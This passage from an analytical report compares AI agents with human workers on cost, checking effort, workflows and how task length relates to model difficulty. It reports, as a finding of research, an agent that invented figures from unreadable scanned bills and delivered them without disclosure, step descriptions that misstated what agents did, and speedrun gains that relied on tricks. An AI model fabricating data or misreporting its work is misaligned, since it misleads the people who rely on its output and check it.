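| $20 | $89.56 | $44.78 | $29.85 | $24.88 |

The comparison with $24.79 assumes that the freelancer always succeeds and that nobody checks the work. Erol and colleagues similarly assume that qualified experts are nearly always right. If freelancers succeeded 80% of the time and each attempt needed a check costing $10, each accepted result would cost about $43.49, and the agent would again be much cheaper.

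The formula also assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, which isn't true of tasks the agent always fails. A cautious client could run the agent once and hire a freelancer if the result is bad. With the same numbers, this costs $2.39 + $10 + 0.5 × $24.79, or about $24.79, so the client saves nothing by trying the agent first.

Checking a model's work can take up much of the time the model saves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares two sets of figures that OpenAI published for GDPval. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. The GDPval paper also counted the time an expert needs to review the work and redo what fails, and found that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Lijo calculates that reviewing every output would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if the model never made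 a mistake.

### When the checker misses errors

The formula for accepted results further assumes that the checker catches every error. Lijo instead asks how expensive a missed error would have to be before the agent stopped being worthwhile:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task / extra errors per task

Suppose an agent saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. The agent is worth using if a missed error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. Fixing a wrong colour on a slide probably takes less time than that, but fixing a wrong figure in a contract may take more.

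A client could save time by trusting the agent's drafts without checking them, but would need good evidence that the agent is reliable enough. In Lijo's example, checking a draft for errors takes five minutes on average, fixing an error takes ten, and missing one wastes ten hours. Checking is worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, the client would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

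Lijo also tested what happens when a checker trusts the agent too much, using an AI model to check figures in short financial briefs. Using the true error rate, the model let no wrong figures through. When it assumed a rate one-tenth as high, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. The experiment had no human checkers, so it doesn't show how strongly people would react, but it does show how a study that records only working time could count careless checking as a productivity gain.

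### Freelance payments as a score

An evaluator can get a human price without paying for a baseline by using jobs that clients have already priced. OpenAI did this for SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs from Upwork. It has 1,488 jobs worth $1 million in total, according to Ben's Bites' *SWE-Lancer*, a newsletter summary. They range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. In some tasks the model writes code, and in others it acts as a manager and picks the best of several freelancers' proposals.

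A model earns the full price of a task for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Evaluators then add up the earnings, according to *SWE-Lancer*, Inspect Evals' guide to an open-source version of the benchmark. The best model in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned just over $400,000.

Scoring by price gives expensive jobs much more weight. Suppose a benchmark has ten $50 fixes and one $32,000 feature. An agent that completes only the fixes solves 91% of the jobs but earns $500, while one that completes only the feature solves 9% and earns $32,000. Clients may well value the second result more, but a total that depends on a few expensive jobs is a less stable measure of ability.

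The $400,000 leaves out the computing bill and the cost of checking the code, and no client paid the model, so it is not a profit or a saving. The total also combines two different kinds of work, coding and choosing proposals. In OpenAI's original results on the 463 tasks in the open-source version, GPT-4o scored 8% on coding and 37% on choosing proposals. Much of a model's total could therefore come from judging solutions that people had already proposed.

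Real payments are still better evidence than estimated ones. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes a similar benchmark of more than 1,100 programming tasks with estimated prices. It gives an average price of about $306 and a total of roughly $1.6 million, but 1,100 tasks at that average would total only about $340,000.

### The expenditure horizon

SWE-Lancer and the formula for accepted results both treat a task as either done or not done. But some work, such as making a program faster, has no natural end. For that work, a research manager would want to know how much improvement a given budget buys.

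METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon* for this kind of work, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones.

METR plots improvement against spending for each side. The agent's curve usually rises quickly and then flattens, as the agent runs out of improvements it is able to find. The human curve keeps rising more steadily. In the notation of a second note, on measures of model ability, by METR (2026), s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the human's. The expenditure horizon is the largest x for which

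s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. All records use eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

For the human curve, METR estimated how much work recent records had taken. It interviewed two leading contributors about six records, which together had taken 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record from the code and discussions, which gave 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates were too low for the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied the model's figures by 1.58, giving about 16 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500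 per 1% speedup.

Six AI models then started from record 78, set in March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000, including computing time for experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

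At METR's rate for humans, $3,300 buys a speedup of about 1.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 found about as much for the same money. With $10,000, a person would be expected to reach 4%, but Opus 4.8 ended at about 1.5%.

The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. Some of the rest depended on tricks such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target. Counting only the acceptable gains would lower the two horizons to at most about $2,250 and $1,250. METR doesn't make this deduction in its headline figures.

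### How reliable is the $2,500?

The human estimate understates the time that human progress took because it leaves out a lot of work. One of the two contributors reported about 500 hours of thinking and talking about ideas over the year, separate from the hours spent on individual records. Spread over that person's 18 records, this is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours that METR counted for the six records. Three of the six records also built on published research, and METR didn't count the researchers' time. It also didn't count the time of people who tried to set a record and failed.

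METR also included computing costs for the agents but not for the people. The omission probably makes little difference to the human costs. The contributors each spent around $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, or very roughly $100 to $300 per 1% speedup. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks its scaffold wasted much of that money, but doubts that a more efficient one would change the horizons dramatically.

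The assumed cost of human work matters much more, as METR's own test shows:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work is 2.5 times cheaper than METR assumed, Opus 4.8's horizon falls by a factor of 27, and GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead of it. METR argues that the ranking of models is more stable than the dollar amounts, and that any reasonable human rate is still useful for summarising an agent's curve. That seems right when models' results are far apart. But the $3,300 figure is too uncertain for a manager to base an agent's budget on.

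Like the horizon based on contractors' success rates, the expenditure horizon is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, and it has no finite value once an agent outperforms people at every budget. METR notes that evaluators can still compare what humans and agents cost to reach a fixed score. This comparison may soon matter because, as The Decoder pointed out at the time, METR's test did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

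METR compared people working alone with agents working alone, so its result doesn't show how much a researcher could achieve with an agent's help. It based the human costs on a contest that people had entered for their own reasons. By its estimate, the 82 records took about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000 at the assumed wage. METR could not have paid for a baseline that large on one task, but using the contest meant relying on people's memories and an AI model's guesses about the hours instead of recorded times.

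### Is an hour of agent work getting more expensive?

Agents' time horizons have grown quickly, but some of that growth may come from spending more on each run. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord looked for evidence of this in a METR chart of how models' horizons grow with spending. Ord divided the cost of an agent's attempt by the time the task would take a person. An agent that spends $20 on a task that would take a person two hours costs $10 per human-equivalent hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

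The models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3, at the task lengths where each was cheapest. The human engineers on the chart cost at least $120 an hour. But agents became much more expensive on tasks near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. These are costs per attempt, so at a 50% success rate a successful two-hour task would cost about $480 with GPT-5, twice the human price, not including the cost of checking the result.

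Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and warns that METR's trend may show what agents can do long before it is affordable. But the chart covers only a few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models seem to have been overestimates. Ord also compared hourly costs with time horizons rather than release dates, so the analysis doesn't directly measure change over time.

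Research from 2026 suggests that some costs are falling while others are rising. METR cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that any fixed level of ability gets much cheaper over time, while the best performance keeps getting more expensive. It also cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improve mainly by completing more tasks, and completing them more reliably, rather than by using less computing on each one.

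Suppose the best agent this year can do tasks of up to one hour, and a one-hour task costs $50. A year later, the same task costs $5, and the best agent can do eight-hour tasks for $800 each. The hourly cost has fallen by 90% for a firm with one-hour tasks, but it has doubled to $100 for a firm that always wants the longest tasks agents can do. Ord has suggested that METR plot agents' hourly costs against their release dates, which would show how quickly the hourly cost of the longest tasks is changing.

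## How people and agents carry out the same work

Identical spreadsheets from a freelancer and an agent don't show how either one was made. Wang and colleagues recorded freelancers and agents at work and compared their steps. The freelancers charged at least ten times what a run of the open-source agent cost.

The researchers selected 287 occupations that involve computer work from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They estimate that the study's five kinds of skill cover 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations. The study's 16 tasks include matching invoices, checking attendance records, drafting a job description and designing a company's landing page. Writing and design have only two tasks each, so the results for those skills are based on few recordings.

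The study recorded three freelancers on each task, for a total of 48 human recordings. The freelancers could use any software, including AI tools. Four agents (ChatGPT Agent, Manus, OpenHands with GPT-4o, and OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4) also did every task, for another 64 recordings. A program scored the work at several checkpoints per task. People averaged 84.6% and the agents 47.3%.

### From clicks to steps

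The recordings consist of clicks, keystrokes and other actions, along with screenshots. The average human recording had 5,831 actions, or 981 after the researchers merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolls. The average agent recording had about 34. Most of these actions mean little alone. For example, someone pressing "h" could be typing an email or a formula. The researchers therefore turned each recording into a *workflow*, a sequence of steps, each with a goal stated in words.

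The software first compares successive screenshots and cuts the recording where the picture changes sharply, for example when someone switches from a browser to a code editor. Zooming in on a page also changes the picture, so a language model then rejoins neighbouring pieces that belong together. For example, widening a column, putting a header in bold and adding borders become one step, "apply formatting to data sheet". The model also groups steps into larger ones, producing a hierarchy that runs from the whole task down to single clicks.

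To compare two workflows, a model pairs up steps that serve the same purpose, and the researchers correct the pairs by hand. The match rate is the number of paired steps divided by the total number of steps in both workflows. For example, if five of a freelancer's six steps and three of an agent's four are paired, the match rate is (5 + 3) / (6 + 4), or 80%. The researchers also measure the share of paired steps that come in the same order in both workflows.

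### Alike in outline, different in detail

Wang and colleagues report that people and agents shared 83.0% of their top-level steps, and that 99.8% of the shared steps came in the same order. Their detailed results give a lower average, 74.6%, across all pairs of a person and an agent. The average is 84.4% when the pairs include only agents that reached the end of the task and people who worked without AI, so the reported 83.0% is closer to this favourable comparison than to the overall average. Two freelancers matched each other on 83.5% of steps. In its main steps, a capable agent's work therefore resembled a freelancer's about as closely as another freelancer's did.

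The resemblance mostly disappears in the smaller steps that make up each matched step. There, the agents matched 34.9% of the human steps when the person had used a program, such as a Python script, but only 7.1% when the person had worked by hand in ordinary software. OpenHands with GPT-4o raised the 34.9% average by reaching 60%, while the other three agents averaged about 27%. But all four matched people who used programs much better than people who worked by hand.

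Agents wrote code to do the work 93.8% of the time, even for design. Most of the exceptions were runs that stalled while the agent was looking for files, before it had anything to program. For the landing page, OpenHands wrote web code when running on one model and used Python to draw a picture of a page when running on the other. ChatGPT Agent tried the design program Figma on one task, spent many steps working out the controls, and then went back to writing code.

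Both results can be true because a step's description depends on how closely one looks. Suppose a freelancer and an agent each merge a firm's invoices and flag the mismatches:

| Broad step | Freelancer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the invoices | Opens each file, copies the rows and pastes them into one sheet | Loads all the files in a loop and joins the tables |
| Flag mismatches | Sorts by supplier, reads down the totals and colours the wrong ones | Writes a rule that compares two columns |
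| Save the result | Chooses "Save as" from a menu | Runs an export command |

The workflows match completely in the first column and hardly at all in the other two. Much of the outline is determined by the task, because a worker has to read the invoices before flagging mismatches and make a sheet before saving it. A nearly perfect match in order is therefore weak evidence that two workers approach a task in the same way.

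Nor does a similar outline mean that the work is good. The skills in which agents' steps matched people's most closely were generally the ones in which agents did worst:

| Skill | Steps matched | Agents' success | People's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 90.0% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Computation | 88.0% | 49.3% | 71.5% |
| Data analysis | 84.5% | 52.1% | 82.3% |
| Writing | 80.3% | 64.6% | 94.4% |
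| Design | 72.1% | 60.6% | 91.7% |

The reversed order may be a coincidence, since there were only 16 tasks. In engineering tasks, agents could follow a fixed procedure until something broke, often while they were setting up software or starting a server. In design tasks, agents skipped steps such as browsing templates and adjusting elements on a canvas, but their work still passed many of the checks.

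### Can the step descriptions be trusted?

All these match rates depend on descriptions that a language model wrote. Wang and colleagues checked the descriptions with a model, which classified the actions as fitting the stated goal in 92.8% of the steps in human workflows and 95.6% in agent workflows. This was a generous test, because they had instructed the model to accept any step whose actions attempted to make progress towards the goal.

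Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*. The team, which includes two members of the original one, reanalysed 38 of the human recordings. They ran the 2025 software with a newer model, GPT-5.4, and had two other models judge whether its step descriptions were accurate. One accepted 30.3% of them and the other 68.6%. The team's new method scored 74.9% and 87.8%. Because the two judges disagreed so much, the true accuracy of the older method is uncertain, but it is probably well below 92.8%.

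The reanalysis also found that people rarely worked straight through a task. They corrected errors in 89% of sessions, searched for something in 87%, and backtracked or revised earlier work in 53%. A flat list of steps hides these detours, which is another reason the order of steps looked so similar. The software can also produce empty steps. *Offloading Score* (2026), which used the software to study how much people rely on AI, got a few with descriptions such as "No meaningful action visible".

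The broad finding about programs is much more reliable than the exact percentages because it doesn't depend much on these descriptions. Anyone can see from a recording whether an agent wrote code.

### A spreadsheet from scanned bills

One of the 16 tasks was to copy figures from scanned bills into an Excel file. The simplest method for a person was to open each image, read the numbers and type them into the sheet. One freelancer instead looked for software to extract the text automatically, but the software read the bills badly and the freelancer eventually abandoned the task.

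An agent also failed to extract the figures. It then made up plausible numbers, put them in a spreadsheet and delivered the file. It did not mention in its written reasoning that it had invented the numbers.

In outline, the agent's workflow looks like the human one: open the bills, extract the data, save the spreadsheet. But Wang and colleagues found that the step descriptions often restated the user's request when an agent had done something else. In one case, the description referred to a script for extracting data from five receipts, although the agent had invented all five entries. A match rate based on such descriptions can therefore count invented data as extracted data. Someone checking the finished spreadsheet would also miss the invention unless they went back to the bills.

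The researchers then added a human workflow for the task to the agent's instructions. This time the agent went through the bills one by one, read the figures, combined them in a spreadsheet and got the right answer. It could evidently read the bills well enough, so its first failure came at least partly from how it went about the task. This is a single case, and the same kind of help did not help an agent that got stuck looking for files in a data analysis task. That agent seems to have known what to do but been unable to operate the file browser.

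In another task, a user supplied companies' annual reports as PDF files. An agent had trouble extracting numbers from them and searched the web for the reports instead. Because the reports were public, this might only have caused a delay, but the search could easily have found a report from the wrong year. It also wouldn't have worked if the files had been a firm's private accounts.

The researchers suggest that training may encourage such behaviour if it rewards an agent for delivering a file and does not check how the agent made it. They did not test this explanation.

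### Extra work by the freelancers

People often reread the instructions partway through a long task, but the agents did not. The researchers suggest that people do this because they forget details or want to avoid a wrong assumption about the next step. Only the second reason would suggest a weakness in the agents, because a model normally has the instructions in the text it processes at every step. The agents did make wrong assumptions, such as grouping entries by date when nobody had asked them to. They made calculation errors in 37.5% of the data analysis cases.

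Skilled freelancers also checked their work as they went, for example by opening an image to see whether it had come out properly or by going back over a calculation. They did this more often when they used code. Someone typing numbers into a spreadsheet sees each one appear, but a script can run without an error message and still produce wrong results. Most of the agents also checked their output, though sometimes only by confirming that a file existed.

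Some freelancers did more than the client asked for. They chose fonts, colours and layouts that made documents look professional, and offered several versions of a logo or website. Two of the three people who designed the landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent made only a laptop version. A client might value these extras highly, but a program that checks whether the work meets the request probably doesn't count them, so the gap in success rates may understate the difference in quality.

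### Freelancers who used AI

The human workers used AI tools in 24.5% of their workflows. In three quarters of those, they used AI for *augmentation*, handing over one step and doing the rest themselves. A designer might ask ChatGPT for ideas instead of browsing examples. In the others, they used it for *automation*, handing over the whole task and then reviewing and debugging the result.

Augmentation changed people's workflows much less than automation did. Workflows with augmentation matched those of people without AI 76.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for automation. The workflows of people without AI matched one another 84.0% of the time. People who used augmentation worked 24.3% faster than those without AI, and people who used automation worked 17.7% slower.

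These percentages come from only about 12 of the 48 recordings, roughly nine cases of augmentation and three of automation. The freelancers also chose whether and how to use AI. Wang and colleagues think that those who handed over whole tasks tended to be less skilled, so they might have been slow without AI as well. In the recordings, automation replaced hands-on work with time spent handling files, conversing with the AI, reviewing and debugging.

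The researchers also tried dividing a task between a person and an agent. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it could not navigate the folders. When a person fetched the files first, Manus completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is like augmentation, except that the agent does most of the work and the person does the step it can't.

### Why agents finish sooner

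On tasks that people and agents both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions. In the recordings that Jiang and colleagues reanalysed, people worked for 68 minutes on average. The same percentage saving would cut that to about eight minutes.

The action counts exaggerate the difference because an agent can write an entire file in one action, while one human action may be a typed phrase. An agent's average action took about three times as long as a person's, but agents were faster overall because each of their actions accomplished much more.

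METR gives a similar explanation for agents' speed on its software tasks. Agents look up less than people do and often write a program in one go, while people write a piece, run it and change it. Many agents also produce code faster than an engineer can type. METR doesn't publish exact times for agents because the times vary greatly with the scaffold and the company running the model.

This advantage can disappear when an agent has to work through the screen. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) compared eight sighted people, eight blind or low-vision people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 everyday computer tasks, such as moving a file, formatting a document and adding a frying pan to an online shopping cart. The agent used a mouse and keyboard, as the sighted participants did, but took 325 seconds per task compared with their 92. It also used about 1.4 times as many actions and succeeded on 78.3% of tasks,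 compared with 99.2% for the sighted participants.

The test instructions slowed the agent down by requiring a new screenshot after every action, but it also worked less efficiently than people. It typed out long web addresses and other text that people copied and pasted, and it never used keyboard shortcuts. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) had already found that even the best of 16 screen-operating agents needed many more steps than the efficient routes people had worked out for the same tasks. The agents in Wang and colleagues' study were probably fast largely because they avoided using the screen.

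Newer agents have largely closed this gap. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed recent models on OSWorld, a benchmark of short desktop tasks. GPT-6 Astra, on a low reasoning setting, scored 90.8% and took about 90 seconds per task. The median task takes a person roughly two minutes, according to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a successor with 108 much longer tasks. People take a median of about 1.6 hours on the longer tasks, while Astra, on a high reasoning setting, averaged about 15 minutes and earned 75% of the available credit.

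This comparison is rough because it sets an agent's average against a human median, and the agent's time includes tasks it did not finish. But on long tasks the difference is large enough that agents are very likely also faster when they work through the screen.

Part of the improvement comes from sending several actions at once, such as clicking a field, typing a name and pressing Enter, without stopping for a screenshot after each one. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted Astra to one action per response, its score on the short tasks stayed at 91.6%, but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. More reasoning can also save time. Gemini 3 Flash took 492 seconds per task on its low reasoning setting and 268 on medium, because on low it kept repeating actions that had already failed.

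### Do newer agents still work this way?

The finding that similarity depends on the level of description has held up well. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, took 30 of the everyday tasks and described each action at several levels. Pressing a key is an *operation*. That keypress may be part of a *method*, such as editing a paragraph, which in turn serves a *goal*, such as finishing a report. They then measured how similar two workers' patterns were at each level, on a scale from 0 to 100:

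| Level | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sighted people | Sighted people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 42.8 | 86.2 |
| Methods | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Goals | 77.5 | 76.8 |

The agent was closer to human behaviour in its methods than in its operations. Broader labels could make any two workers look more alike, but they don't explain the rise in the middle column, because similarity among the people fell between operations and methods. This study supports the 2025 result with a different measure, a newer model and an agent that worked mainly through the screen.

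At least one leading model no longer turns to code by default, so the claim that agents program nearly everything needs qualifying. On the long tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly 37% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to other software, and about the same share on operating the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections. These figures come from one run per task, and tasks built around graphical programs naturally call for more clicking than the 2025 tasks did.

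Checking their work no longer clearly distinguishes people from agents. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 verified its work more often than the sighted participants did. Yet a common failure for the agent in the same recordings was to complete every step except the last, such as pressing "Save" or "Apply". The agent also made fewer corrections than people and rarely looked for help or closed windows it no longer needed.

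Agents on the longer tasks showed the same weakness in correcting mistakes. Verification took 9.8% of their activity, but noticing and repairing errors took less than 7%. They had plenty of errors to fix, since they fully completed at most 14% of the tasks.

These results don't show whether newer agents would still invent the figures on a bill. Poor vision is probably less of an obstacle than it was in 2025, given Astra's scores on tasks it had to do from screenshots. *OSWORLD 2.0* found that the agents it tested, all older than Astra, tended to guess when information was missing, even though they could ask a simulated user, but only six of its 108 tasks were designed to test whether an agent would ask.

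## Whether tasks that take people longer are harder for models

A time horizon uses human time as a measure of difficulty, so it assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. That would be fairly safe if both worked in the same way. But agents often write code for jobs that people do by hand, so what makes a task slow for a person may hardly affect an agent. Suppose a person needs four hours for each of these tasks:

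| What takes the person four hours | How hard it probably is for an agent |
|---|---|
| Typing out a program whose design is already settled | Easy, because models write code faster than people type |
| Reading a long manual to find one setting | Fairly easy, if the model can process the whole manual |
| Looking up how several standard tools work | Easy, if the model learned this in training |
| Copying 1,000 invoices into a spreadsheet | Easy if one script can handle them all, harder if the agent has to read each scan |
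| Finding the one idea that solves a puzzle | Unpredictable, since the model may find it at once or never |

All five tasks are equally difficult if judged by human time alone. Human time can still be a useful measure if the differences it doesn't capture roughly cancel out over many tasks.

### How well length predicts success

In METR's original study, tasks that took people longer were mostly harder for models. Kwa and colleagues averaged the models' success rates on each task and compared the averages with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks (an R² of 0.83). The models also tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models.

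The fit is so good partly because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. Almost any measure of difficulty would rank picking a shell script out of four files as easier than speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-chip code. Human time could fit this well overall and still be poor at separating 10-minute tasks from 20-minute ones. Averaging over models, from GPT-2 to o3, also improves the fit by smoothing out each model's particular successes and failures. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that tasks of the same human length vary widely in difficulty for models.

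On about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed, so a 50% chance of success doesn't describe most of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models: in 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. That share would have been about 60% if the chance of success had depended only on how long the task takes people.

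A firm with a task that takes a person four hours would therefore learn more from trying the agent on a similar task than from knowing the task's length.

### Why longer tasks might be harder

The usual explanation is that a longer task has more steps that all have to go right. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks.

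In 2025, Toby Ord proposed a model in which an agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a person would need for the task. An agent that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks would then succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly than this on long tasks, and Ord concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on.

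Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The chance of success halves with every 16 hours of length on easy tasks, and with every hour on hard ones, so the hazard is constant within each task. Yet the average success rate falls slowly, from 58% at two hours to 45% at four and 36% at eight, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. A curve of success against length can't distinguish this case from one in which the agent's hazard declines during a task.

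If the hazard is constant, four successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a four-hour task. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all four runs should therefore be four times shorter than its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which found that this length was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, so repeated runs were more alike than a constant hazard would allow.

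Zhao offers two possible explanations. The hazard may rise during a task, or human time may measure difficulty only loosely. Zhao's estimates for five leading models in METR's older data also suggest that the hazard is neither constant nor declining, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths to tell the two explanations apart.

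### One long task or many short ones

If difficulty comes from steps that depend on each other, adding unrelated work shouldn't make a task longer in the way that matters here. METR therefore doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one long task. It also doesn't count a search for a few items hidden in ten million words, because many workers could each search a part.

In the invoice example from the table, a person needs about 100 times as long to copy 1,000 invoices as to copy ten. If an agent reads each scan separately and gets 99.9% of them right, it has a 99% chance of copying ten without an error, but only a 37% chance of copying 1,000 without one. If the invoices are all in the same digital format and the agent writes one script, it is about as likely to get 1,000 right as ten. If the firm scores the work by the share of correct invoices, the agent that reads the scans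 averages 99.9% on both tasks.

Whether a longer job is also harder for a model depends on the agent's method and the scoring rule. METR leaves out work that divides easily, which makes human time a better predictor of difficulty for models within its own tasks. But as a result, we can infer little from its time horizons about jobs that take people a long time mainly because they are repetitive.

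### The flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

Even on METR's tasks, difficulty doesn't rise steadily with human time. In their reanalysis of 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian used *item-response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing. From a table of which students answered which questions correctly, these methods estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. A question that even strong students get wrong must be hard. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions:

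log-odds of success = ability − β × difficulty

METR's standard method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a *spline*, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can be steep in some places and flat in others. They required only that the curve never fall, and they used the same curve for every model. The spline predicted held-out results better than the best straight-line version on all 12 of their measures.

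The curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat from two to 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for models, on average. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Part of the reason may be that METR's contractors spent time reading instructions and submitting their work, which makes short tasks take longer for people without making them harder for a model.

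The flat stretch matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes. For six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some lie outside METR's confidence intervals. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the latest horizons change little, but a chart of doublings overstates how much models improved as they crossed this range.

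Among longer tasks, too, difficulty for models could stay flat or rise steeply over some ranges of length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new tasks should follow the old pattern, and a straight-line fit would not show a departure from it. This is a particular concern for tasks that take people a week or more, for which most of the human times are estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities directly, without converting them to human time. After they adjusted the scale to match METR's as closely as possible, the two charts were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of overall performance on its tasks, even where the conversion to minutes is misleading.

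### Fields where length matters less

METR tested the assumption outside its own tasks in July 2025. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used published scores on nine benchmarks and, where the data allowed, estimated how steeply success fell as tasks got longer. On METR's own tasks, each doubling of task length multiplied a model's odds of failure by about 1.8. METR considered a time horizon meaningless for any benchmark where this figure was below 1.28 for most models.

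Length predicted difficulty well on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, but poorly on questions about videos. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. The reason may be that a question about a long video doesn't take many more steps to answer. Video length is also a poor measure of human time, since a person can skip through an hour-long video in a few minutes. The video results are therefore weak evidence that human time predicts difficulty poorly.

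GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is more relevant because its question lengths are the times people took to answer. Weaker models did worse on questions that took people longer, but the relationship was weaker for the best models, which did well on nearly all the questions. Price was no better a measure of difficulty on the freelance jobs in SWE-Lancer, where o1's success was not significantly related to what the client had paid.

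How hard a task of a given length is for models also depends on the field. Models could complete much longer tasks in programming than in operating a computer through its screen, so a one-minute task on the screen was about as hard for them as an hour or so of programming. Models have since improved a lot at operating computers, but *OSWORLD 2.0* found in 2026 that length still predicted success only partly. Of the tasks that took people over two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, compared with 44.4% of those under 30 minutes. Many of the short tasks were hard because agents had to see and operate the screen accurately.

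*Think Fast* (2026) found more consistency in models that answered without writing out their reasoning. A model's horizons on separate benchmarks were mostly within a factor of ten of its overall horizon. But the analysis left out cases where a model's score barely changed with task length, and a factor of ten is still the difference between half an hour and five hours.

### Doublings on a nearly flat curve

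The largest study outside software, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found only a weak relationship between how long tasks take people and how hard they are for models. In the study, 41 models wrote answers to examples of more than 6,000 workplace tasks. People with experience in each occupation estimated how long the task would take and judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits.

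The models succeeded 60% of the time overall. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate from there by only 6.6 percentage points. The same kind of curve fitted to METR's data was four times as steep, so a tenfold increase in length would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%. In half of the 22 job families, including legal work, length had no statistically significant effect.

Mertens and colleagues suggest that the curve is flat where longer tasks don't involve many more steps that depend on each other. Random errors in people's time estimates could also flatten it, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR.

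The test format may be another reason for the weak link between task length and success. Each task was a self-contained description of about 150 words, and the models had to answer in at most 700. A project that takes a person a week because of meetings, files and revisions may have become a short writing exercise while still being labeled as a week of work. The study therefore shows that the time a task takes people barely predicts whether models succeed on written answers of this kind, and it provides weaker evidence about the full jobs.

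When success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, a small gain in success greatly lengthens a model's horizon. Mertens and colleagues found that the leading models' horizons doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's original study, yet their failure rate would take more than two years to halve. For a model that succeeds on about half of tasks at some length, doubling the horizon requires a gain of about two percentage points on this curve, compared with about 15 on METR's. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. Comparisons of doubling times between fields need to account for the slopes of the curves.

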